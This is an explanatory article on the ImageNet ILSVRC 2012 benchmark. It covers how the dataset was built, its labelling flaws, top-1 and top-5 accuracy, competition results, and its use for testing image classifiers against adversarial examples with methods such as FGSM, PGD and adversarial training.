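# The ImageNet 2012 benchmark (ILSVRC 2012): its contents, top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and its use in testing robustness

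## Image classifiers, ImageNet and adversarial examples

ILSVRC 2012, or ImageNet-1k, is a fixed set of about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including "ostrich", "giant panda" and "gibbon". Its makers assembled it for a competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). Since 2012, researchers have used the set to train programs that name the object in a photograph and to compare their accuracy. It later became common to use the photographs to test robustness as well. In the best-known form of this test, researchers check whether a program still gives the right answer after someone has slightly altered an image to fool it.

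### What an image classifier does

An image classifier is a function from pixels to classes. Each pixel of a colour image consists of three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the input is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software usually divides these numbers by 255 before classification, so that they run from 0 to 1.

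The output is one score per class, 1,000 in all. These raw scores, the logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1. For example, with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and that class is the classifier's answer.

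A classifier turns its input into an output through layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. For each training image with label $y$, the software computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is small when the correct class has a high probability. It then computes the gradient, which gives how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Most attacks on classifiers start with the same calculation applied to the pixels, holding the parameters fixed and computing how each pixel would have to change to increase the loss.

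A classifier can do well on its training images by memorising them, so researchers evaluate it on images held back from training. They use a validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. The organisers of ILSVRC never released the 2012 test labels, and the rules on the ImageNet site allow no more than two submissions a week to its scoring server. A team with unlimited submissions could tune its program to the test set. Many papers therefore report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. One is *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), an early study of attacks and defences on ImageNet.

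### Three things called ImageNet

The name covers a collection, a competition and a benchmark.

The full ImageNet collection contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Each category is a synset, a set of synonymous words that stands for one concept in WordNet, a lexical database of English.

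ILSVRC was a competition held every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants had to name objects and, in some years, also draw boxes around them or find every object in a scene.

The ILSVRC 2012 benchmark is the data for that year's classification task. The organisers kept it fixed while the full ImageNet collection went on growing, and ImageNet (2017) announced that the classification data was still unchanged. "ImageNet accuracy" in a paper, without further comment, nearly always refers to accuracy on this set. Only the training images are strictly a subset of ImageNet, though people describe the whole benchmark that way. According to ImageNet (2012), the organisers gathered the validation and test photographs separately and removed duplicates.

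ImageNet (2010) billed the first ILSVRC as a "taster competition" alongside PASCAL VOC, an older contest with 20 classes. The winners in 2010 and 2011 computed hand-designed image features and passed them to a fairly simple statistical classifier. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, which learns small filters from data and applies each one at every position in the image. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the network, which became known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. Its error rate was about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Russakovsky and colleagues call that year a turning point, and by 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

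### Small changes that alter the answer

A year after that win, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described a flaw in such networks. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong class $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

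Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of pixel values; the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet classified a set of randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" after they had been altered, though they looked unchanged. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that is the same root-mean-square measure as in the paper's other experiments, a typical pixel value changed by less than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

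Later work mostly turned the problem round. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε and ask whether any change within it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition: an input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if its distance from $x$ is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. The assumption behind this is that so small a change leaves the true class as it was. Two ways of measuring the distance are common on ImageNet:

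$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i| \qquad\qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single number in the image. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used attacks with a budget of ε = 4/255 in this norm. This budget allows all 150,528 numbers to change at once, each by at most 4 of 255 levels up or down. Some papers, including Kurakin and colleagues', write the same budget as ε = 4.

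The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change to an image rather than the change to each value. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one colour value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about two thirds of 1/255. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 puts the image at an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1 from the original. Budgets in the two norms are therefore not comparable, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

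In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up over many input dimensions. Suppose a linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, and every weight has magnitude 0.01. An attacker who can change each input by up to 4/255 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds only 0.00016 to the score, but 150,528 of them add about 23.6. For comparison, a lead of 5 in the logits between two classes gives a probability above 99%. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and typically shift the score by about 0.06. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

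That account explains why attacks can require little computation, but it did not settle why adversarial examples exist. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still mentions only "some attempts to explain the phenomenon" in its review of earlier work.

### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. The main distinction between goals is whether the attacker wants any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong class (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and has two main options, which are to query the model many times and learn from its answers, or to build adversarial examples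 on a different model and hope that they transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training images.

Papers use the term "black-box" differently. In *CIARD* (2025), a paper on training small robust networks, it means that the attacker sees only the model's output. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a competition whose black-box attackers did not know which defence they faced. Athalye and Carlini hold that a black-box attacker may well know the defence and lacks only its exact parameters.

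White-box attacks are the more demanding test, and Carlini and colleagues recommend them even to researchers with no interest in security. A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge of it also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse isn't true. In support of this, Djilani (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against defended models in *RobustBlack* and found that the most advanced attacks struggled even against simple defences that used adversarial training.

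### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear account into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, θ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value would increase or decrease the loss. The sign function throws away the size and keeps only +1 or −1. So every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction hurts the model, and the whole attack costs one gradient computation. For a targeted attack one puts the target class in place of $y$ and subtracts instead of adding. In a much-reproduced example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also shows, a change of about one level per colour value turns GoogLeNet's "panda"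 into "gibbon". (GoogLeNet was the network that won the 2014 classification task.)

FGSM would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack if the loss were linear in the pixels. In a real network, the gradient changes along the way, so one large step can miss the best perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as meant to be fast rather than optimal. Kurakin and colleagues measured a top-1 error (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong) of 63% to 69% on ImageNet images altered with FGSM, for budgets between 2 and 32 levels.

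The obvious improvement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back. For the ℓ∞ norm, Π does this by clipping each colour value. If a value started at 100 and the budget is 4 levels, Π resets anything above 104 to 104 and anything below 96 to 96. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one level per step and used five steps for a budget of 4. A targeted version, aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, fooled an undefended network on more than 99% of images.

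PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful attackers run it several times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at different altered images but at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from small images, and they note that isolated points with much higher loss could exist that PGD never finds.

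### Adversarial training

If attacks are this cheap, one can generate them during training and teach the network to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part, the maximum, is the attack: for a given image, find the change δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it minimises the average of these worst-case losses instead of the average loss on clean images. In practice the two alternate:

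1. Take a batch of training images and attack them, using the network as it currently stands.
2. Update the parameters on the altered images, with their original labels.
3. Repeat with fresh attacks, since those from an earlier round exploit a network that no longer exists.

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation. Ten PGD steps per image mean ten extra gradient computations for every update, so early work used the one-step FGSM to generate training examples instead. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network against a one-step attack. Its top-1 accuracy under that kind of attack at a budget of 4 levels rose from 27.2% to 74.0%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Under the many-step version of the same attack, it scored 7.5%, against 5.5% for the undefended network. The network had learned to resist only the weak adversarial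 examples that the one-step attack produced during training.

If training found the true maximum loss for every image, a small maximum would guarantee that the loss stays small under every permitted change. PGD finds a large loss but does not guarantee that it is the largest.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Most papers on adversarial examples measure how well a model resists attack. Researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may lower it.

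Guaranteed resistance is a matter of proof. For some models one can show, image by image, that no change within the budget alters the answer, and certified accuracy is the share of images that have such a proof and the right class. It approaches the true figure from below. For the same model, images and budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack} \le \text{clean accuracy}$$

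The last step assumes that the attacker may also leave an image alone.

Researchers also test, with no attacker involved, how much accuracy drops when photographs are blurred or foggy, or come from a different source than the training images. They can estimate this drop by averaging over a sample of images, which is far easier than finding a worst case, but sampling hardly ever finds rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching.

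A classifier's accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

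## What the 2012 dataset contains and how it was built

Russakovsky and colleagues give the following counts for the 2012 classification and localisation tasks.

| Part | Images | Images per class | Images with boxes | Boxes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | 523,966 | 593,173 | public |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 64,058 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 | withheld | withheld |

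Each image is labelled with one of the 1,000 classes. Image classifiers need only these labels. The organisers added bounding boxes for a second task, in which entrants also had to locate the object. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the visible part of an object.

The largest training class has almost 1.8 times as many images as the smallest. In the validation set, every class has 50 images, so each class contributes 0.1% of the score and each image contributes 0.002 percentage points.

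### Choosing the 1,000 classes

WordNet arranges its synsets in a hierarchy, from general concepts down to specific ones. The organisers picked 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another. For example, "whippet" is a class, so its ancestor "dog" cannot be one.

For the 2010 list of 1,000 classes, the organisers drew synsets at random from those that ImageNet then covered, and removed by hand any that seemed too obscure. In 2011 they introduced the localisation task and changed 321 synsets, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that are hard to put a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and the list has not changed since. According to ImageNet (2021), the 1,000 classes were unaffected when the ImageNet team removed 2,702 synsets under "person" from the full collection because they might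 cause problematic behaviour in models.

The resulting list leans heavily towards animals. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, count 269 classes of wild animals besides the dogs, and add that the organisers consulted no wildlife experts. Dogs and wild animals together make up nearly four in ten classes. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, count 49 classes of clothing, 44 of wheeled vehicles and 26 of musical instruments. Only three classes are kinds of people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". The list has many similar dog breeds, including 24 terriers. This matters for attacks as well as for ordinary accuracy, because an untargeted attack succeeds even if it only makes a model mistake one terrier for another.

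The organisers' rule that no class may be an ancestor of another excludes only one kind of overlap, although they described the 1,000 classes as free of overlap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) list several other kinds in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. A "car wheel" is part of a "sports car", and most computer keyboards have a "space bar", yet all four are classes. "Tusker" is a class alongside the Indian and the African elephant, both of which are tuskers. The researchers sorted 151 problematic classes into 48 groups.

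### From search query to label

For each synset, the organisers sent all its synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the organisers added more queries. They appended a word from a parent synset if that word also appeared in the class's WordNet definition. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type", so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

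Most images that a search engine returns are unusable. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the procedure to build a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they planned on about one good image in ten, a rate similar to the original's. To find the good images, the ImageNet team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Over 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label the full collection. Each worker saw a grid of candidate images with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. The team told workers to accept images even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, which kept the pictures varied.

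Workers make mistakes and disagree, so several of them voted on each image. Some classes need more votes than others: five workers might be necessary to agree on a Burmese cat, but far fewer on a cat. The organisers therefore set the threshold separately for each class:

1. They took a random sample of the candidate images for the class and had at least ten workers vote on each.
2. From these votes they built a table giving the probability that an image is good, given the votes for and against it.
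3. For each remaining candidate, they collected votes until the table showed enough confidence.

If sample images for a class nearly always ended with a clear majority after two early "yes" votes, two "yes" votes would be enough for a new image in that class. If later voters often overturned the first two, the procedure would ask more people.

The search query determined each image's label, and workers voted only on whether to keep or discard the image. They did not choose among the 1,000 classes, so a worker who saw a sled dog under the heading "Siberian husky" had no way of knowing that "Eskimo dog" was also a class, and had little reason to reject the image.

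Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how much this matters. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and gathered about 14 possible labels for each image by combining the original label with the top predictions of ten networks. They then asked new workers the original question about one label at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original one.

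Some of these images contain objects from two classes, so both labels are correct. But workers often accepted as many as ten labels for an image in which they saw only one object. When Tsipras and colleagues showed the most likely labels side by side and asked for the main object, the workers selected far fewer labels. The form of the question therefore caused much of the confusion, which would have arisen even with careful workers.

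The workers' votes filtered out few near misses, so a label's quality depends largely on the search engine. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that networks could tell apart but workers could not, probably because the searches for the two classes had returned cleanly separated images. For other pairs, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", they suspect that the searches mixed up the two classes and the workers could not sort them out. No network did much better than chance on the worst pairs.

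The task materials also introduced errors. Workers judging "laptop" and "notebook" images saw overlapping Wikipedia links. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, which also have their own class. The organisers' spot check found 99.7% of labels correct, but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set with trained annotators in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and judged about 12% of its original labels incorrect.

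In a separate procedure for the boxes, one worker drew a box around one object, a second checked that it fitted tightly, and a third checked whether every object of the labelled class had a box. Drawing a box takes much longer than answering a yes-or-no question, so checking each box took less time than having several people draw it and comparing the results. The organisers mixed in images with known answers to catch careless checkers. In a trial on ten ImageNet categories, 97.9% of images had all their boxes and 99.2% of boxes fitted well.

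### What the photographs look like

Most of the photographs are in colour and measure around 500 by 400 pixels. Before classification, software usually shrinks and crops them, often to a square from the centre.

The labelled object tends to be large, filling 35.8% of the picture in an average class, compared with 24.1% in the older PASCAL VOC contest. An object that fills 35.8% of the picture and has the same proportions as the frame spans about 60% of the width and height. Objects of this size mostly remain in the picture after the crop. Object size varies widely between classes, though, and in the 537 classes with the smallest objects the average is 24.1%, the same as in PASCAL VOC.

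Many images show more than their single label describes. Kisel and colleagues reproduce a photograph of a crowded desk, labeled "computer mouse", in which they count objects from at least 11 other classes, including a monitor, a printer and an iPod. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually reflects the query that retrieved the image, so it may not name the most prominent object.

### Hidden test labels and the public validation set

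For the 2012 evaluation, the organisers collected 150,000 photographs that were not in ImageNet and divided them at random into 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. According to the ImageNet page for that year's challenge, they released the validation images with labels in June and the test images without labels in July. Entrants had until the end of September to submit their answers. The organisers published the test labels after the first challenge, in 2010, but have withheld them in every later year.

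To get a test score, a researcher needs an approved account on the ImageNet site and must upload a text file of 100,000 lines, one for each image. Each line lists the model's five most likely classes in order, according to the dataset guide for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The server returns a score but doesn't show which answers were wrong.

At least one team has broken the limit of two submissions a week on a large scale. Between November 2014 and May 2015, a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times, including more than 40 times in five days, according to the organisers' statement on the ImageNet site. The organisers ruled that the team's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised. The organisers explained that anyone who tests many similar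 versions of a model can pick the one that happens to score best and let the test data guide further research.

Nothing prevents researchers from doing this with the validation set. They commonly use it to choose a network design and training settings, and then report accuracy on the same images. A rough calculation gives the scale of the problem. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation of its score on 50,000 random images is

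$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0018$$

or 0.18 percentage points. If 200 equally good models made their errors independently, the best of them would score about half a point too high by luck alone. Real models make many of the same errors, so the gain from picking the best is smaller. Recht and colleagues, whose new test set allowed a direct check, found little sign that such tuning had distorted ImageNet results.

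Researchers accept the risk because the validation set is far more convenient than the test set. They can score a model in private, as often as they like, see which images it got wrong, and compare the result with a decade of earlier papers. Robustness researchers also need public labels, because an attack such as PGD normally requires the correct label, and only the training and validation images have public ones. Validation scores are also a fair substitute for test scores, because the two sets are random parts of one collection, and a model tuned on neither should do about equally well on both. In 2026 Volkov and colleagues described top-1 accuracy on the validation set as the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, and most papers still compute it with the 2012 labels.

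The test set has changed once since the competition ended. On October 10, 2019, the organisers posted an update on the ImageNet site. According to the TensorFlow guide, it replaces "just a few images", and Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, describes it as a fix for corrupted files. Each test image accounts for 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, so the update could hardly alter a score. It did not change the validation set. Repackaged copies of the dataset have also had faults. TensorFlow's developers had to correct the validation labels in their copy, and later the colours of about 12 images.

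### How training and validation images differ

The organisers collected the validation and test images together and divided them at random, but took the training images from the existing ImageNet collection. Ideally, they would have divided all three sets at random from one pool. Although the collection procedure was the same, the resulting images differ. The training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr, whereas the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. The organisers also gathered the validation and test images up to three years after the training images.

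Kisel and colleagues found classes whose training and validation images clearly differ. In the "canoe" class, most training images show canoes, but many show kayaks and other boats. All 50 validation images show kayaks, for which ImageNet has no class. They tested these images on OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions and needs no training on ImageNet's labels. It classified 48% of the images correctly when the class was described as "canoe" and 100% when it was described as "kayak".

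In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. The training images also show that building many times, but they include a much wider range of other buildings. A network could therefore score 68% on the class by recognising only that building.

OpenCLIP scored 86.1% on the training images and 84.6% on the validation images. Since it had not learned from the labels of either set, the 1.5-point gap suggests that the validation set is slightly harder overall, for reasons other than memorisation.

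Part of that gap comes from duplicates. Before the challenge, the organisers promised to remove any validation or test photograph that was also in the training data. But 797 validation images have an exact copy in the training set, always under a different label, probably because the organisers looked for duplicates only within each class. A network that has memorised the training label will get the validation copy wrong.

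When Kisel and colleagues left these 797 images out, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.6% to 86.5%, and OpenCLIP's rose from 84.6% to 85.3%. The unrounded scores imply that EfficientNetV2 had given the expected answer on about 27% of the duplicates and OpenCLIP on about 44%, even though EfficientNetV2 was more accurate overall. One would expect this if EfficientNetV2 had learned the other label during training.

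Replacing the odd images would make new scores incomparable with old ones. Kisel and colleagues also see a case for keeping the mismatch between the training and validation sets, because classifiers in practical use never receive images from exactly the same source as their training data. Even an ordinary validation score therefore involves a mild distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on.

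### Blurred faces

Only three classes are kinds of people, but people appear throughout the dataset, including in images of chairs, dogs and beer. To protect their privacy, Yang and colleagues, who include two of the 2012 organisers, ran a commercial face detector on the training, validation and test images and had crowd workers correct its results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. In 106 classes, more than half of the images contain a face. The share of images with a face ranges from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a fish.

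To measure how blurring affects accuracy, Yang and colleagues trained 15 network designs, from AlexNet to much deeper ones, once on the original images and once on images with blurred faces. They tested each network on validation images of the kind it had trained on, and repeated every run three times. With blurring, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, from about 70%. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, fell by 0.4 points from about 89%. Covering the faces with a grey box reduced accuracy slightly more, by 0.9 points for top-1 and 0.7 for top-5. Networks trained on blurred images performed about as well as the others when retrained for new tasks, even for recognising attributes of faces.

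The loss was much larger for objects that people wear or hold close to the face. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.7 points for "mask" and 8.9 for "harmonica".

More surprisingly, accuracy also changed in two classes whose images mostly contain no human faces. When networks were trained on blurred images instead of the originals, top-1 accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.0% for "Eskimo dog" and rose from 46.3% to 63.2% for "Siberian husky". The two breeds look so alike that a network's choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred images happened to favour a different label. Top-5 accuracy, which gives credit whichever of the two labels is ranked first, changed by less than half a point in both classes. A large change in top-1 accuracy for a single class can therefore reflect little more than a switch between two similar labels.

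Blurring faces does not guarantee anonymity, since clothing or build may still identify someone. The team nevertheless planned to replace the unblurred version with the blurred one, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to know which version each paper used, because blurring alone could account for a difference of half a point.

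## Top-1 and top-5 accuracy and why both are reported

Top-1 accuracy judges a model by its highest-scoring class alone, and top-5 accuracy by its five highest-scoring classes. If image $i$ has the original label $C_i$ and the model's five best classes, in order, are $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$, then over $N$ images

$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_{i1} = C_i] \qquad\qquad \text{top-5} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i \in \{c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}\}]$$

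The expression $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Many papers, especially older ones, give the error instead, which is one minus the accuracy.

Suppose a photograph labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple. A model gives "apple" a probability of 0.50, "strawberry" 0.35, and three other fruits most of the rest. The prediction counts as wrong for top-1 accuracy, because the first answer is "apple", but right for top-5 accuracy, because "strawberry" is among the five most probable answers. If "strawberry" had come sixth, the prediction would count as wrong for both. A correct first answer is always among the top five, so top-5 accuracy is never lower than top-1 accuracy. The order of the five answers does not affect top-5 accuracy.

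A model that guesses at random has a top-1 accuracy of 0.1% and, if its five guesses are all different, a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%. In the 2014 competition, an entry from the University of Isfahan had a top-5 error of 99.5%, the same as random guessing.

### Why the organisers allowed five answers

Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so the organisers labelled one class per image. The strawberry and the apple are their own example. As Russakovsky and colleagues explain, an algorithm has no way of knowing which of the two fruits to name. They therefore allowed up to five answers per image and ignored the wrong ones as long as one matched the label. They wrote the error as

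$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where $d$ is 0 if the answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. For the strawberry image the five values of $d$ are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error.

In the first two competitions the organisers also computed top-1 error and a third measure, hierarchical error, in which some mistakes count more than others. Hierarchical error uses the same formula, but $d$ becomes the height of the lowest concept in the ImageNet hierarchy that covers both the answer and the label. A concept's height is the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a concept with nothing below it. If "terrier" had only individual breeds directly below it, its height would be 1, so mistaking one terrier breed for another would give $d = 1$. The lowest concept that covers both a dog and a container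 ship is very general and many levels up, so confusing them gives a much larger $d$.

All three measures ranked the entries in the same order. From 2012 on, the organisers used only top-5 error because it was the simplest measure and the best suited to the data. Identical rankings were more likely then than they would be now, because the top two entries were more than five percentage points apart in both 2010 and 2011.

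### Competition results from 2010 to 2014

The table gives the top-5 error of the best two teams each year, counting only entries trained on the data that the organisers provided.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | XRCE | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | UvA | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | ISI | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | NUS | 13.0% |
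| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | VGG | 7.3% |

The class list kept changing until 2012, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The winning error fell by a factor of 2.4 from 2012 to 2014.

AlexNet's developers also submitted a version trained on extra images from the full ImageNet collection, and its error was 15.3%. This second figure has caused some confusion about the size of their win. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) gives the lead as 10.8 points, which is the gap between 15.3% and the runner-up's error. When trained only on the provided data, AlexNet led by 9.8 points.

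Accuracy varies widely between classes, which the averages don't show. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014, so no single model matched these figures overall. In 121 classes, the best entry got every test image right. The lowest accuracy for any class was 59.0%, and the hardest classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant". Accuracy averaged 97.0% for natural objects and 92.8% for man-made ones.

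### Two people take the test

For comparison, the organisers had two people do the same task. Each test image appeared beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs per class, and the annotator picked five classes. The list placed similar classes together and could be searched by text. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which classes existed, so both annotators practised first.

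The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct class in the list. Labelling took about a minute per image on average, though images of some dog breeds and some bird or monkey species took several minutes.

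The organisers then sorted the errors on the 1,500 images by cause. The table leaves out a few rarer causes and about five images whose labels the organisers judged wrong.

| Cause | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | First annotator (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the image | 24 | 12 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or similar | 6 | 0 |
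| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator overlooked the class | – | 18 |
| Too few example photographs | – | 4 |

The annotator could often identify a tiny object from its surroundings, such as a quill from a few feathers near a hand. GoogLeNet was much better at telling breeds and species apart. The images in the first row show a limit of top-5 scoring. They usually contained objects from many more than five classes, so even five answers could miss the label.

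The 5.1% often quoted as "human error" on ImageNet is the error rate of one well-practised person. The gap between the two annotators suggests that practice matters a lot. They also made different mistakes. On 204 images that both labelled, at least one of them was right on all but five, an error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Achieving 2.4% in practice would require knowing which annotator to believe, but the result suggests that several people working together would do better than one.

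Models have since gone well past the first annotator, with top-5 errors below 1%.

### How top-1 became the headline figure

*Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on running neural networks with less precise arithmetic, says that most researchers still preferred top-5 accuracy because many classes are hard even for people to tell apart. The thesis itself uses top-1 accuracy because it better reflects the damage from imprecise arithmetic.

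The same sensitivity matters for comparing good models. Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models*, a list drawn from the timm software library of image classifiers, includes two versions of a large network called EVA-02. One has a top-1 accuracy of 90.054% and a top-5 accuracy of 99.042%, and the other has 89.946% and 99.010%. On the 50,000 validation images, they differ by 54 images in top-1 but only 16 in top-5. At 99% top-5 accuracy, a model can improve on only about 500 images.

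Public rankings helped make top-1 accuracy the main measure. Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, ordered its ImageNet list by top-1 accuracy, as Byerly et al. note in their review of its 40 best entries. Robustness research also mostly uses top-1; to lower top-5 accuracy, an attacker has to push the correct label out of the model's top five predictions.

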